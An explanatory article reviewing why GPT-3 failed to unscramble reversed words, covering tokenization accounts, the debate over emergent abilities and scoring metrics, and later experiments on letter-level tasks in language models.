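# GPT-3's word-unscrambling results: gains with model size and failure on reversed words

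## 2020 to 2022: tokenization as the explanation

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI researchers Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested all eight on five puzzles that ask for an English word whose letters have been disturbed. Random insertion puts a punctuation mark or a space between the letters. Cycling moves letters from the end of the word to its beginning. Two anagram tasks shuffle the middle of the word, one keeping the first and last letters in place and the other the first two and last two. The fifth puzzle gives the word spelled backwards. In few-shot testing, where the prompt includes solved examples, scores on the first four puzzles rose with model size, but no model solved even half a percent of the reversed words.

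GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words, rather than as letters. Explanations of its trouble with letter puzzles usually start from this fact. Brown and colleagues also started there. They noted that GPT-3's encoding averages about 0.7 words per token, so a model has to work out what is inside its tokens and pull them apart to solve any of the five puzzles.

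The remark about tokenization applies equally to all five puzzles, because Brown and colleagues built them from the same 10,000 common English words and used one tokenizer throughout. With 100 solved examples in the prompt, the largest model recovered 67% of the words that had a symbol between their letters and 0.44% of the reversed ones. Tokenization alone cannot explain this gap. Brown and colleagues wrote only that none of the models could solve the reversed words, and they offered no separate cause.

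The need for search does not explain GPT-3's failure on reversed words either. Brown and colleagues pointed out that in the cycling task and both anagram tasks, the scrambled string does not determine the answer, so the model has to search for a word that fits. A reversed word has exactly one answer, which a one-line program can find. If search made these puzzles hard, reversal should have been one of the easy ones.

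### One word through the tokenizer

A more specific version of the tokenization account explains the results better. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the method behind GPT-3's tokenizer, builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging characters or pieces that often appear side by side, so common runs of letters become single tokens. OpenAI's notes on tiktoken, its tokenizer software, give the example of "encoding", which BPE will often split into "encod" and "ing". Before merging, a fixed pattern cuts the text into separate runs of letters, digits and punctuation. This pattern appears in the source code of Texar, an open-source toolkit that includes the GPT-2 tokenizer, and GPT-3 uses the same scheme. Merges happen only within a run, so a letter cannot merge with a full stop.

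*The “spelling miracle”*, a 2023 LessWrong post on how GPT-3 came to know any spelling, lists the encoding of " mayonnaise", with its leading space, as the three integers 743, 6415 and 786. Nothing in those integers shows that the word contains a y or a double n. The post also compares " cheese", which is one token, with "C-H-E-E-S-E", which is eleven, one for each letter and hyphen.

The splits described here for the distorted forms of "mayonnaise" are inferred from the tokenizer's rules. The exact splits in the cycled, anagrammed and reversed strings depend on the list of merges, but the order of the letters determines much of the result.

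| Form | String | What stays in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | mayonnaise | everything, in three tokens |
| Random insertion | m.a!y/o.n n/a!i.s/e | all ten letters, each in a token of its own |
| Cycled by three letters | isemayonna | two unbroken runs, "ise" and "mayonna" |
| Milder anagram | manoiyanse | the first two letters and the last two |
| Reversed | esiannoyam | nothing longer than one letter, except the double n |

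The inserted symbols make the puzzle easier. Each letter stands between two characters that are not letters, so no merge can hide it, with the small exception that the tokenizer's pattern treats an apostrophe followed by s, t, m or d as a contraction. The model receives the word already spelled out and has to ignore the symbols and join the letters.

Cycling a word's letters breaks the word in one place. At most one token can span the point where the original end meets the original beginning, and every other token contains consecutive letters from the original word in their original order. The easier anagram task keeps the first two and last two letters in place, though token boundaries don't necessarily fall next to them, and the harder task keeps only the first and last letters in place.

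In a reversed word, any token of two or more letters spells part of the original word backwards, apart from coincidences such as the double n in "mayonnaise". The token may also belong to an unrelated word. For example, "mayonnaise" reversed is "esiannoyam", which contains "annoy". To answer correctly, a model has to know the letters of each input token in order, reverse them, and regroup them into output tokens, whose boundaries may not match those of the input. The task of removing symbols inserted into a word requires only the regrouping.

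The five tasks differ in how much of the word's forward order survives into the tokens. This difference fits GPT-3's highest and lowest scores well, but it fits the middle scores less well. Cycling preserves far more order than the milder anagram task, yet the largest model scored about 40% on both. The scores are also consistent with another explanation, that web text contains many typos and spelled-out words but very few words written backwards.

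### The prediction of 2020

A testable forecast for the tokenization account appeared in late 2020 in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020). Lukas Finnveden sorted GPT-3's results into eleven categories and plotted each against loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rather than against model size. Performance in most categories rose in a roughly straight line, but Finnveden read scrambling and arithmetic as flat at first and then rising very fast. Finnveden favoured the explanation that these tasks are narrow, so a model that starts to solve them soon does so nearly every time.

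Brown and colleagues had described performance on the same scrambling tasks as growing smoothly with model size, and more steeply for random insertion. The two accounts differ partly because Brown and colleagues plotted a separate line for each puzzle, while Finnveden plotted one averaged line for the whole category on a different horizontal axis.

A commenter under the post accepted that scores stay flat and then rise quickly as models grow, and blamed BPE for it. The commenter argued that rearranging letters is not difficult in itself, but that tokens hide spelling like a cipher, so a model has to memorize the spelling of a great many tokens before its score shoots up. The commenter predicted that the curves would be much smoother, and that much smaller models would match the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, if developers wrote numbers digit by digit, varied how the tokenizer cuts words during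 training (a technique known as BPE-dropout), or fed models characters.

Tokenization is a plausible explanation for the plateau. It is less convincing for the failure on reversed words, because a model that had learned the spelling of its tokens well enough to solve 40% of the milder anagrams should also manage a task with one fixed rule and one answer. Tokenization could still explain both results if anagrams require less complete knowledge of spelling. Someone who knows English and roughly which letters a string contains can often guess the word, while reversing a string also requires knowing the order of the letters.

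### What the models knew about spelling

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, looked for the first kind of knowledge in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and the same tokenization as GPT-3. They took its embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the model's input, and trained a separate network to use them to answer 26 yes-or-no questions per token, one for whether the token contained each letter of the alphabet. According to *The “spelling miracle”*, the network was right about 94% of the time. The questions covered only whether a letter was present, not how often it occurred or where. Kaushal and Mahowald gave GPT-J no puzzles, so it neither read nor wrote reversed words.

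GPT-J never had access to the letters in words, so Kaushal and Mahowald proposed two sources for its knowledge of them. The first is grammar, since an adverb probably contains an l and a y. They tested this and found that it explains only part of the knowledge. The second is that the same word is split into different tokens depending on spaces, capitals and typos, so a model benefits from learning what the versions have in common. To test that, they trained simple word-embedding models on text in which each word had some chance of an unusual split. For example, " schematics" might become " schema" and "tics" instead of the standard " sche", "mat" and "ics". Letter knowledge peaked when the chance was one in ten and declined beyond that. This modestly supports the BPE-dropout part of the 2020 prediction, though the models were far simpler than GPT-3.

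The LessWrong post also has evidence about letter order. It describes a trial in which davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had adapted to follow instructions, got one worked example and then had to spell an ordinary token forwards, in capitals separated by hyphens. The trial covered about 60% of GPT-3's vocabulary, and the model spelled roughly 85% of those tokens correctly. So it could access the letter order of most tokens, at least when it could write the letters out one at a time. The 2020 reversal puzzle didn't allow this, because the model had to produce the finished word at once.

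### Hyphens between the letters

The best-measured test of the period appears in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In December 2022, they tested davinci-003, a later member of the GPT-3 family, on reversal and unscrambling, with and without hyphens. The prompt without hyphens included 50 solved examples. The hyphenated version had a hyphen after every letter in both the question and the answer, which made the strings longer and left room for only 25 examples. A reversal answer counted as correct only if the whole string was right. In unscrambling, any other English word made from the same letters also counted.

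In the sample prompts, the model receives a backward string such as "rewols" and writes "slower", the same direction as in the GPT-3 paper. The unscrambling task was harder than either GPT-3 anagram task because it kept no letters in place.

Huang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, T5-small (60 million parameters), on the same tasks, and varied whether its input and output were tokens or letters. Each cell of the table gives the percentage correct, first for strings whose tokens had appeared in T5's training examples, then for strings with new tokens.

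| Model and format | Reversal | Unscrambling |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, tokens in, tokens out | 49.29 / 0.25 | 97.80 / 2.91 |
| T5-small, tokens in, letters out | 99.15 / 5.73 | 92.29 / 3.67 |
| T5-small, letters in, tokens out | 53.42 / 17.94 | 99.46 / 72.96 |
| T5-small, letters in, letters out | 99.80 / 97.26 | 97.68 / 71.21 |
| davinci-003, plain | 46.40 / 45.00 | 50.80 / 38.20 |
| davinci-003, hyphens | 75.80 / 73.40 | 16.20 / 14.00 |

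(For davinci-003 the two figures do not really separate familiar from new tokens, because its vocabulary differs from T5's.)

On reversal, the hyphens added between 28 and 29 points with half as many examples, which is good evidence that tokens were part of the difficulty. But even without hyphens, Davinci-003 reversed about 46% of strings, against 0.44% for the GPT-3 of 2020, and it still worked on subword tokens (OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* lists its encoding as p50k_base). The strings, the prompt and the model's training all differed from those of 2020, so we can't tell what produced the rise. Still, the result shows that a model of this kind can learn a good deal of reversal without ever receiving single letters.

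The same hyphens had the opposite effect on unscrambling, cutting davinci-003's score by 24 to 35 points. Fewer examples may have contributed, and Huang and colleagues suggested that letter-by-letter input may make what GPT-3 learned in its original training less useful. That seems right to me given the design, since the model's knowledge of English words is mostly about ordinary tokens, and the hyphens removed those from both the question and the answer.

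The experiments with small T5 models show the effects of reading letters and writing letters separately. For reversal with familiar tokens, letting T5 write letters fixed nearly all of the problem, while letting it read letters barely helped. With new tokens, it needed both. For unscrambling with new tokens, T5 needed to read letters, but the form of the output hardly mattered. These results are also the closest thing from 2022 to a test of the claim about small models. With letters as both input and output, a model with 60 million parameters reversed 97% of strings made of new tokens, compared with 0.25% when the same model used tokens for both. However, T5 was trained on 20,000 examples of the task, while GPT-3 was given the task in a prompt.

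In another test of reading backward words, Huang and colleagues hid a reversed word in a string of 24 letters, gave davinci-003 the word's definition, and asked for its normal spelling. They reversed the words because, in their view, subword tokenization "trivially reveals forward words", which is similar to the "mayonnaise" argument above. Davinci-003 found 47% to 76% of the words across four versions of the test. On two of those versions, guessing at random among words that fit the definition would have scored 9.4%.

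### Spaces, numbers and written steps

In May 2022 Peter Welinder, then OpenAI's vice president of product, wrote on Twitter that GPT-3 was surprisingly bad at reversing words and that teaching it to reason could get around the problem. Yuvi (2022), in *Teaching Eleuther A I's G P T J 6 B to reason*, quoted the thread and tried the approach on GPT-J with a different puzzle, finding ordinary, unreversed words in a jumble of letters. The model missed "insomnia" and "protest" even when given extra examples, but found them with a prompt that broke the problem into steps. Yuvi described the reported examples as cherry-picked.

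Another user showed GPT-3 how to write a word backwards in stages: space out the letters of "alphabet", number them, reverse the numbered list, drop the numbers, then join the letters in pairs. The user then set a harder task, which was to read a backward version of "The rain in Spain stays mainly in the", complete it, and write the result backwards. GPT-3 produced the sentence in normal spelling but wrote "falls" where the backward text had "stays", so it was probably recalling a famous line more than reading the letters. Its attempt to write the words backwards failed completely.

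In the most telling of these trials, a user trained GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, on spaced letters followed by the same letters in reverse. The spacing kept the letters from being grouped into multi-letter tokens, but after long training the model still had not learned to reverse them. It learned almost at once when the user put a number beside each letter. The user was recalling the format from memory and gave no scores, but the result suggests a second obstacle besides tokenization, which is that a small model can lose track of which position to copy next.

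None of these trials tested a range of model sizes on both letters and tokens, so the other half of the 2020 prediction, that the curves would become smooth, was still untested at the end of 2022.

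## 2022 to 2026: the emergence label and the argument about metrics

While users were trying hyphens and numbered letters on GPT-3, researchers began a separate debate about how its scores rose with model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a graph of scores against model size, the scores for such an ability stay near the level of random guessing and then climb well above it. They added that nobody could predict an emergent ability by extending the trend from smaller models.

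Word unscrambling is one of the eight examples of emergence in Wei and colleagues' main figure. The task comes from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, and is not one of the five GPT-3 puzzles. It gave models two solved examples, whereas Brown and colleagues gave up to 100. Wei and colleagues' table of emergent abilities does cite the GPT-3 paper, but only for arithmetic. They list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging with the 13-billion-parameter model, and four- and five-digit sums with the 175-billion-parameter model.

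Jason Wei, the emergence paper's first author, includes a GPT-3 word puzzle in a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. He credits the GPT-3 paper with "leveraging few-shot examples for word denoising" at 13 billion parameters, which almost certainly means random insertion. He lists BIG-Bench word unscrambling under the 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, a Google model family. Reversed words are on neither list, since no GPT-3 model could solve them.

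The label involves some judgement. Two of the paper's authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and acknowledged that "near-random" is a subjective boundary. They counted word unscrambling as emergent, but they put another BIG-Bench task, "cycled letters", among those where no model beat chance, not even PaLM with 540 billion parameters. Yet GPT-3 had solved about 40% of the cycled words in Brown and colleagues' version, which gave more examples in the prompt. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the label depends on the particular test as much as on the ability.

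### The case that the jumps come from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They started from the observation that a model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as the model grows. If this also holds on a particular task, the chance *p* that the model gets any one token of the answer right rises smoothly too. In their illustration, a model with *N* parameters has a loss per token of (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a constant and α is negative, and *p* is exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α).

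Exact match requires every token to be right. If the answer has *L* tokens, and each is right with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is *p* to the power *L*. (Schaeffer and colleagues note that tokens are not really independent, but use this as an approximation.) The average number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises. Token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, roughly measures this.

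Here is an example with made-up values of *p*:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match, one token | Exact match, two tokens | Exact match, five tokens | Average wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 0.5 |

Each row adds 20 points to *p*. For five-token answers, the first step adds about 3 points to exact match and the last adds 42, so the exact-match graph looks flat and then rises sharply. The number of wrong tokens falls by one at every step.

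Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy appeared to jump with model size, but the improvement looked smooth when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. With more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

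They also looked at the BIG-Bench tasks that earlier researchers had labelled emergent. More than 92% of the labels came from two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full marks if the model puts the most probability on the right option and nothing otherwise. When they switched to the Brier score for some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks, which measures how far the model's probability for the right option is from 1, the jumps disappeared.

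None of these experiments rescored answers to word-unscrambling tasks. The GPT-3 outputs were numbers, and the LaMDA tasks were multiple choice. BIG-Bench word unscrambling uses exact match, so it fits the pattern in the count, but a count can't show how its curve would look under another metric.

The arithmetic results have critics too. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that a model answering 2724 instead of 9724 is off by 7,000 but only one token away from the right answer. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the larger test on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% can look like part of a gentle slope.

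### What the argument explains about GPT-3's word puzzles

The answer to each GPT-3 word puzzle is one common English word, usually one or two tokens long. For a one-token answer, expected exact-match accuracy is *p*, the probability of getting that token right, because errors can't compound across tokens.

Even with only two tokens per answer, steady improvement could look abrupt. GPT-3's random-insertion score rose from 0.11% at 125 million parameters to 27% at 13 billion and 67% at 175 billion. If every answer had two independent and equally difficult tokens, these scores would imply values of *p* of about 3%, 52% and 82%, a fairly even rise of 7 to 8 points per doubling in model size. But the second token is rarely as hard as the first. Once a model has correctly written "encod", the remaining letters leave few ways to finish the word. So compounding over output tokens probably explains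 little of the curve.

The argument about metrics explains even less about the failure on reversed words. The random-insertion and reversed-word tasks use the same answers and the same exact-match rule, so the metric can't account for the gap between their scores.

Errors could still compound inside the model. To recover a ten-letter word, a model may have to keep track of all ten letters, and a small error rate on each would make many answers wrong. But that would be a real feature of how the model solves the puzzle, and scoring the output differently would not remove it.

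### The scores as log-odds

Percentages can also exaggerate a late jump because they squeeze together differences near zero. A rise from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the number of right answers by ten but barely shows on a graph of accuracy. Log-odds spread these differences out. For an accuracy *a*, the log-odds are ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), so 50% becomes zero, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7.

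Researchers often study benchmark scores on a log-odds scale. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes earlier work that fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to scores plotted against the logarithm of training compute. Such a curve becomes a straight line when the scores are converted to log-odds.

Applied to GPT-3's random-insertion scores, the conversion gives:

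| Model size | Accuracy | Log-odds | Accuracy gain per doubling since the previous row | Log-odds gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.11% | −6.8 | | |
| 13 billion | 27% | −1.0 | about 4 points | 0.87 |
| 175 billion | 67% | +0.7 | about 11 points | 0.45 |

Accuracy measured in percentage points rises more than twice as fast above 13 billion parameters as it does below that size, but the late jump disappears in log-odds, where the rate of improvement falls by about half.

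The smallest model's score is the least reliable, because 0.11% is only 11 words unscrambled correctly out of 10,000. If the count had been 6 or 20 by chance, the early gain would be about 0.96 or 0.78 per doubling, still well above 0.45.

On reversed words, the largest model's 0.44% accuracy corresponds to log-odds of about −5.4, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored almost the same. Log-odds magnify small improvements near zero, but they still show almost no gain between these two models, while random insertion gained 1.7 in log-odds between the same two models.

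This calculation only rescales accuracy, so it can't replace data on the probability that GPT-3 assigned to each correct token. That probability could have risen a great deal on reversed words without the right answer ever becoming the model's first choice. Berti and colleagues' complaint about logarithmic axes also applies here, because the slope looks gentle in log-odds even though the largest model solved 40 more words in every hundred than the next-largest.

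### Partial credit for an unscrambled word

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether exact match was hiding earlier progress. For six BIG-Bench tasks, including word unscrambling, they measured LaMDA's cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the right answer. On word unscrambling, the loss was already falling among models that got almost every word wrong. But the loss curve also had a bend, which they called an "elbow", where exact match began to rise sharply.

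This is the most direct evidence on an unscrambling task, and it partly supports both sides. Small models were improving in a way that exact match didn't show, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But the bend also appears in a continuous measure, so exact match didn't cause all of it.

Wei and colleagues also rescored three other tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. They left out word unscrambling because they considered exact match the only sensible metric for it. Their alternatives, such as BLEU and ROUGE, give credit for words shared with the correct answer, so they can't give partial credit to a one-word answer. A score based on individual letters would be possible, but it would give high marks to a wrong word or a non-word if most of the letters were in place.

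Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tried token edit distance on BIG-Bench word unscrambling. It improved steadily at first as models grew, then went flat. It predicted exact match poorly, which still rose suddenly, and it did not separate easy words from hard ones. One possible reason, which Wu and Lo did not test, is that small models first learn to answer with a single short word, reducing the number of token changes needed even when the word is wrong.

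They also tried their own measure, which compares numerical representations of the answer and the target, and gives no credit if the answer contains a letter that the target lacks. This measure ranked easy and hard words correctly, but it was also a poor guide to exact match. So the smooth replacement that Schaeffer and colleagues found for arithmetic doesn't carry over easily to unscrambling.

### Jumps in the probability itself

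The metric argument assumes that the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly. In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues reported cases where it doesn't (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*). They studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs of each size, which differed in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values.

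In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it assigned to the correct next token stayed very small for much of training, then rose abruptly between one saved checkpoint and the next. The timing varied with the random seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

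Baherwani and colleagues also found part of the cause. The jump coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. They recovered most of the improvement by taking the attention patterns of up to 16 attention heads from just after the jump and imposing them on the copy of the model from just before it.

That is strong evidence against the idea that every jump comes from scoring, but it doesn't show that GPT-3's word scores jumped for the same reason. The models were far smaller than GPT-3, and the tasks were repetition, pattern completion and similar exercises. The main tests also tracked one example at a time. An average over thousands of different words could still rise smoothly if the model learned them at different times. The jumps also occurred during training, while GPT-3's curves compare finished models of different sizes.

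*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares finished models. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers trained 200 to 250 small models of each size on counting and addition, changing only the random seed. At some sizes, the runs split into successes and failures, with few in between. In further experiments with language models, the split remained under a continuous metric. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with model size, but a graph with one run per size could show a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on which group each run fell into.

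The GPT-3 graphs show only one model at each size, so some of the bends in the curves may be due to chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the failure of all eight models on reversed words, unless the probability of success was low at every size.

Other work also finds jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point on three BIG-Bench tasks when performance is plotted against the model's general prediction loss instead of its size. Berti and colleagues note that the same research found jumps on two multiple-choice exams even under continuous scores. But they also describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of thousands of models on twelve common benchmarks, none of which showed the classic sharp transition.

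The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. The published accuracies for GPT-3's word puzzles are not enough to determine whether its gains on them reflect such changes.

### Sharp, predictable or useful

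The debate often combines three questions that can have different answers: whether a curve is sharp, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether the ability is useful.

Whether a curve looks sharp depends partly on how many models are on it. Each GPT-3 model up to 13 billion parameters is less than three times the size of the one before, but the last is more than 13 times the size of its predecessor. The late rise in random insertion falls entirely within that gap, where the curve's shape is unknown. Ruan and colleagues used more models and found a smooth S-shaped curve for BIG-Bench word unscrambling, a task that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent.

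A smooth curve can still be hard to predict. Suppose someone in 2020 had seen only GPT-3's random-insertion scores at 125 million and 13 billion parameters. Extending a straight line through those two scores would have predicted about 42% for the largest model if they were plotted in percentage points, or about 91% if plotted in log-odds. The largest model actually scored 67%, roughly halfway between, so neither scale would have given an accurate forecast.

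Ruan and colleagues predicted scores on BIG-Bench word unscrambling much more accurately by replacing model size with a measure of general capability, which they calculated from standard benchmarks. They fitted a curve to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate, including for newer models released after the researchers published their formulas. Predictions from training compute alone were much less accurate, probably because different model families perform differently with the same amount of compute.

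Wu and Lo object that forecasts of this kind usually include some models that have already passed the point where scores start to rise sharply. Ruan and colleagues say they could often predict the rise from models that scored only slightly above chance, but even that requires a few models that have begun to improve. GPT-3's scores on reversed words barely rose with model size, so there was almost no improvement to base a forecast on.

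For someone who needs the unscrambled word, exact match is the right measure, because better log-odds don't help if the word is still wrong. Jason Wei lists word denoising as emerging with the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, but that model still got nearly three-quarters of the random-insertion words wrong. The largest model failed on a third of them, while a short program that deletes everything except letters would have solved them all.

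## 2023 to 2026: what later models and experiments show

By 2023, GPT-4 could restore whole sentences in which every word was scrambled. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) took 418 sentences from recent news reports, shuffled all the letters within each word, and asked several models to recover the text. In one example, the input begins "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs" and the answer begins "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters".

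The experiment scored answers by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. GPT-4 removed more than 95% of the distance between the scrambled text and the original. This figure is not the share of sentences it restored exactly, since one wrong word in a long sentence adds little to the distance. Davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo, Falcon-180B and Llama-2-70B did much worse on fully shuffled words. The gaps between models were small when the first and last letters stayed in place, as they do in GPT-3's harder anagram task.

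Scrambled words are easier to solve in a sentence. On its own, "wno" could be "now", "own" or "won", but between a golfer's name and a tournament only "won" makes sense. Short words also have few possible arrangements, and a model can guess many longer words from the news story's topic. GPT-3 had to solve each word without any of this help. Cao and colleagues draw a similar contrast with BIG-Bench word unscrambling, which also uses single words without context.

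"Unnatural Error Correction" (2023) reports that GPT-4 recovered nearly all of the text when letters within words were shuffled, even though shuffling drastically changes how a word splits into tokens. The paper does not establish why GPT-4 did so much better than the other models, but suggests training on text full of errors, or scale, as possible reasons.

### Letters in order, with something between them

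Later models also do well on a task similar to random insertion, the puzzle GPT-3 solved best. In *CUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) introduced a benchmark of letter tasks and tested open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters. In one task, "inverse spelling", the model is given a word with spaces between its letters and must write the word normally. This is almost the same as random insertion with spaces as the only symbol, and the models did very well on it with four examples in the prompt.

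Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, put an invisible character after every character in a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.5%, while Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three invisible characters after each character, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6% of the problems and Qwen3-30B solved 2.2%. Qwen3-30B's score with single insertions rose to 72.8% when it was told to remove the invisible characters before solving the problem. These scores depend on mathematical ability as well as reading, and the models had the context of a whole problem.

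One of Zhuo and colleagues' results supports the tokenization account of GPT-3's scores. When they inserted the letter A instead of an invisible character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two As each time. The tokenizer often merged a single A with the letter beside it, and the odd result disappeared when they forced every character into its own token. GPT-3's puzzle used punctuation and spaces rather than letters. A space can merge with the letter after it, but the resulting token still contains only one letter.

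In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on ordinary tokens internally rebuild words from separate letters. They gave Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B questions split into one letter per token. At each layer, they compared the model's internal state at every letter with the embeddings of ordinary tokens and kept the five best matches. At the best layer, these matches included between 51% and 97% of the question's original tokens, depending on the model and the test.

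The researchers then tested whether the models used the rebuilt words by subtracting the part of the internal state that pointed towards each word. Accuracy dropped substantially when the subtraction started in the early layers, but changed little when it started in later layers. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the first five layers reduced the rebuilding.

Larger models handled separate letters better. On an easy science test, separating the letters lowered Qwen2.5's score by 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion. GPT-3's steep gains on random insertion may have come from a similar improvement, but this is a guess, because outside researchers can't examine GPT-3's internals. Yang and colleagues always kept the letters in their normal order, so their results don't explain how a model would solve an anagram or read a word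 backwards.

### Reversed words since GPT-3

No one appears to have published a rerun of GPT-3's five puzzles on models from 2025 or 2026. No one seems to have published a test of current models on reversed words that separates direct answers from step-by-step reasoning and from code either, although such scores may exist outside the research literature. GPT-3's 2020 score of 0.44% on reversed words should not be read as a limit on today's models, since Davinci-003 was already reversing about 46% of strings in 2022 without writing out any steps.

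Reasoning could help with reversal, because a model can spell out the letters before it answers. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of tasks with answers that a program can check, o3-mini, a model trained to reason, averaged 63.5%, about 22 points more than the best model without such training. But that average covers many kinds of task, so it is weak evidence about reversal. Success with code would not show whether a model knows how words are spelled.

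The most recent direct score comes from a small experimental model. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) added spelling to the model's input by combining each token's usual embedding with embeddings for its first 16 bytes (in English, one byte is one letter), each marked with its position in the token. They trained models with and without this change on the same text in the same order, then tested the largest pair, which they call the 816M models, with three examples in each prompt.

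| Task | Questions | Ordinary embeddings | Embeddings with spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 2,450 | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 2,450 | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write a word backwards | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The added spelling more than doubled the counting score but did not improve reversal. Both models tended to repeat the word unchanged, such as writing "wheat" instead of "taehw". Rabe and colleagues conclude that reversing a word requires a procedure for handling its letters as well as knowledge of what they are.

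That conclusion is plausible, but this test is weak evidence about GPT-3's failure because the task was the opposite one. GPT-3 was given a reversed word and had to write the original, common word, whereas these models were given a common word and had to write its reversal, a string they had probably never seen, when almost everything in their training favoured the normal spelling. They also received spelling information only in the input and still wrote ordinary tokens, whereas Huang and colleagues' small T5 models reversed words best when they wrote single letters.

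The sample is also too small to distinguish a model that can't reverse words at all from one that rarely succeeds, like GPT-3. At GPT-3's success rate of 0.44%, a model would get none right in a random set of 100 words about 64% of the time.

### Learning which letters are in a token

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, trained small models from scratch in an artificial language to study how models learn about letters. Each "word" was a random string of four, six or eight letters, and each word was one token. The training covered 19 tasks, 12 of which changed letters, such as deleting every r or capitalising every third letter. The other seven moved, replaced or removed whole words.

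Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for much of training and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer. Cosma and colleagues counted a skill as emerging once accuracy passed 0.5%, which marks the start of learning rather than mastery. GPT-3's score on reversed words would fall just short of this threshold. The team scored answers by exact match, but cites earlier work in which less strict measures had the same turning points.

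One explanation for the sudden rise comes from percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join into a connected network. In this account, tokens are dots on one side of a page, letters are dots on the other, and the model gradually learns links between tokens and the letters they contain. At first the links form small, separate clusters, and the model has learned only isolated facts. Once there are enough links, the clusters join up, and the model begins to apply what it has learned much more generally.

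The theory also predicts how long this should take. With word length fixed, the delay should grow with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply it by about 1.41. Published figures for four-letter words allow a rough check:

| Model | Steps before the rise, 8,192 words | Steps before the rise, 16,384 words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million parameters | 180,000 | 260,000 | 1.44 |
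| 150 million parameters | 81,000 | 110,000 | 1.36 |

Both ratios are close to the prediction. This is good evidence for the square-root rule, but other theories could predict a similar delay, and the experiment did not directly show the links joining up.

In four of the 12 letter tasks, the models practised reversing text or restoring reversed text, either word by word or as a whole sentence. The published curves average all the letter tasks, so they don't show when the models learned reversal or whether they learned it as well as the other tasks. Backward words were also easier for these models to read than for GPT-3, because any altered word was split into single letters, while GPT-3's tokenizer could group a backward word's letters into misleading pieces.

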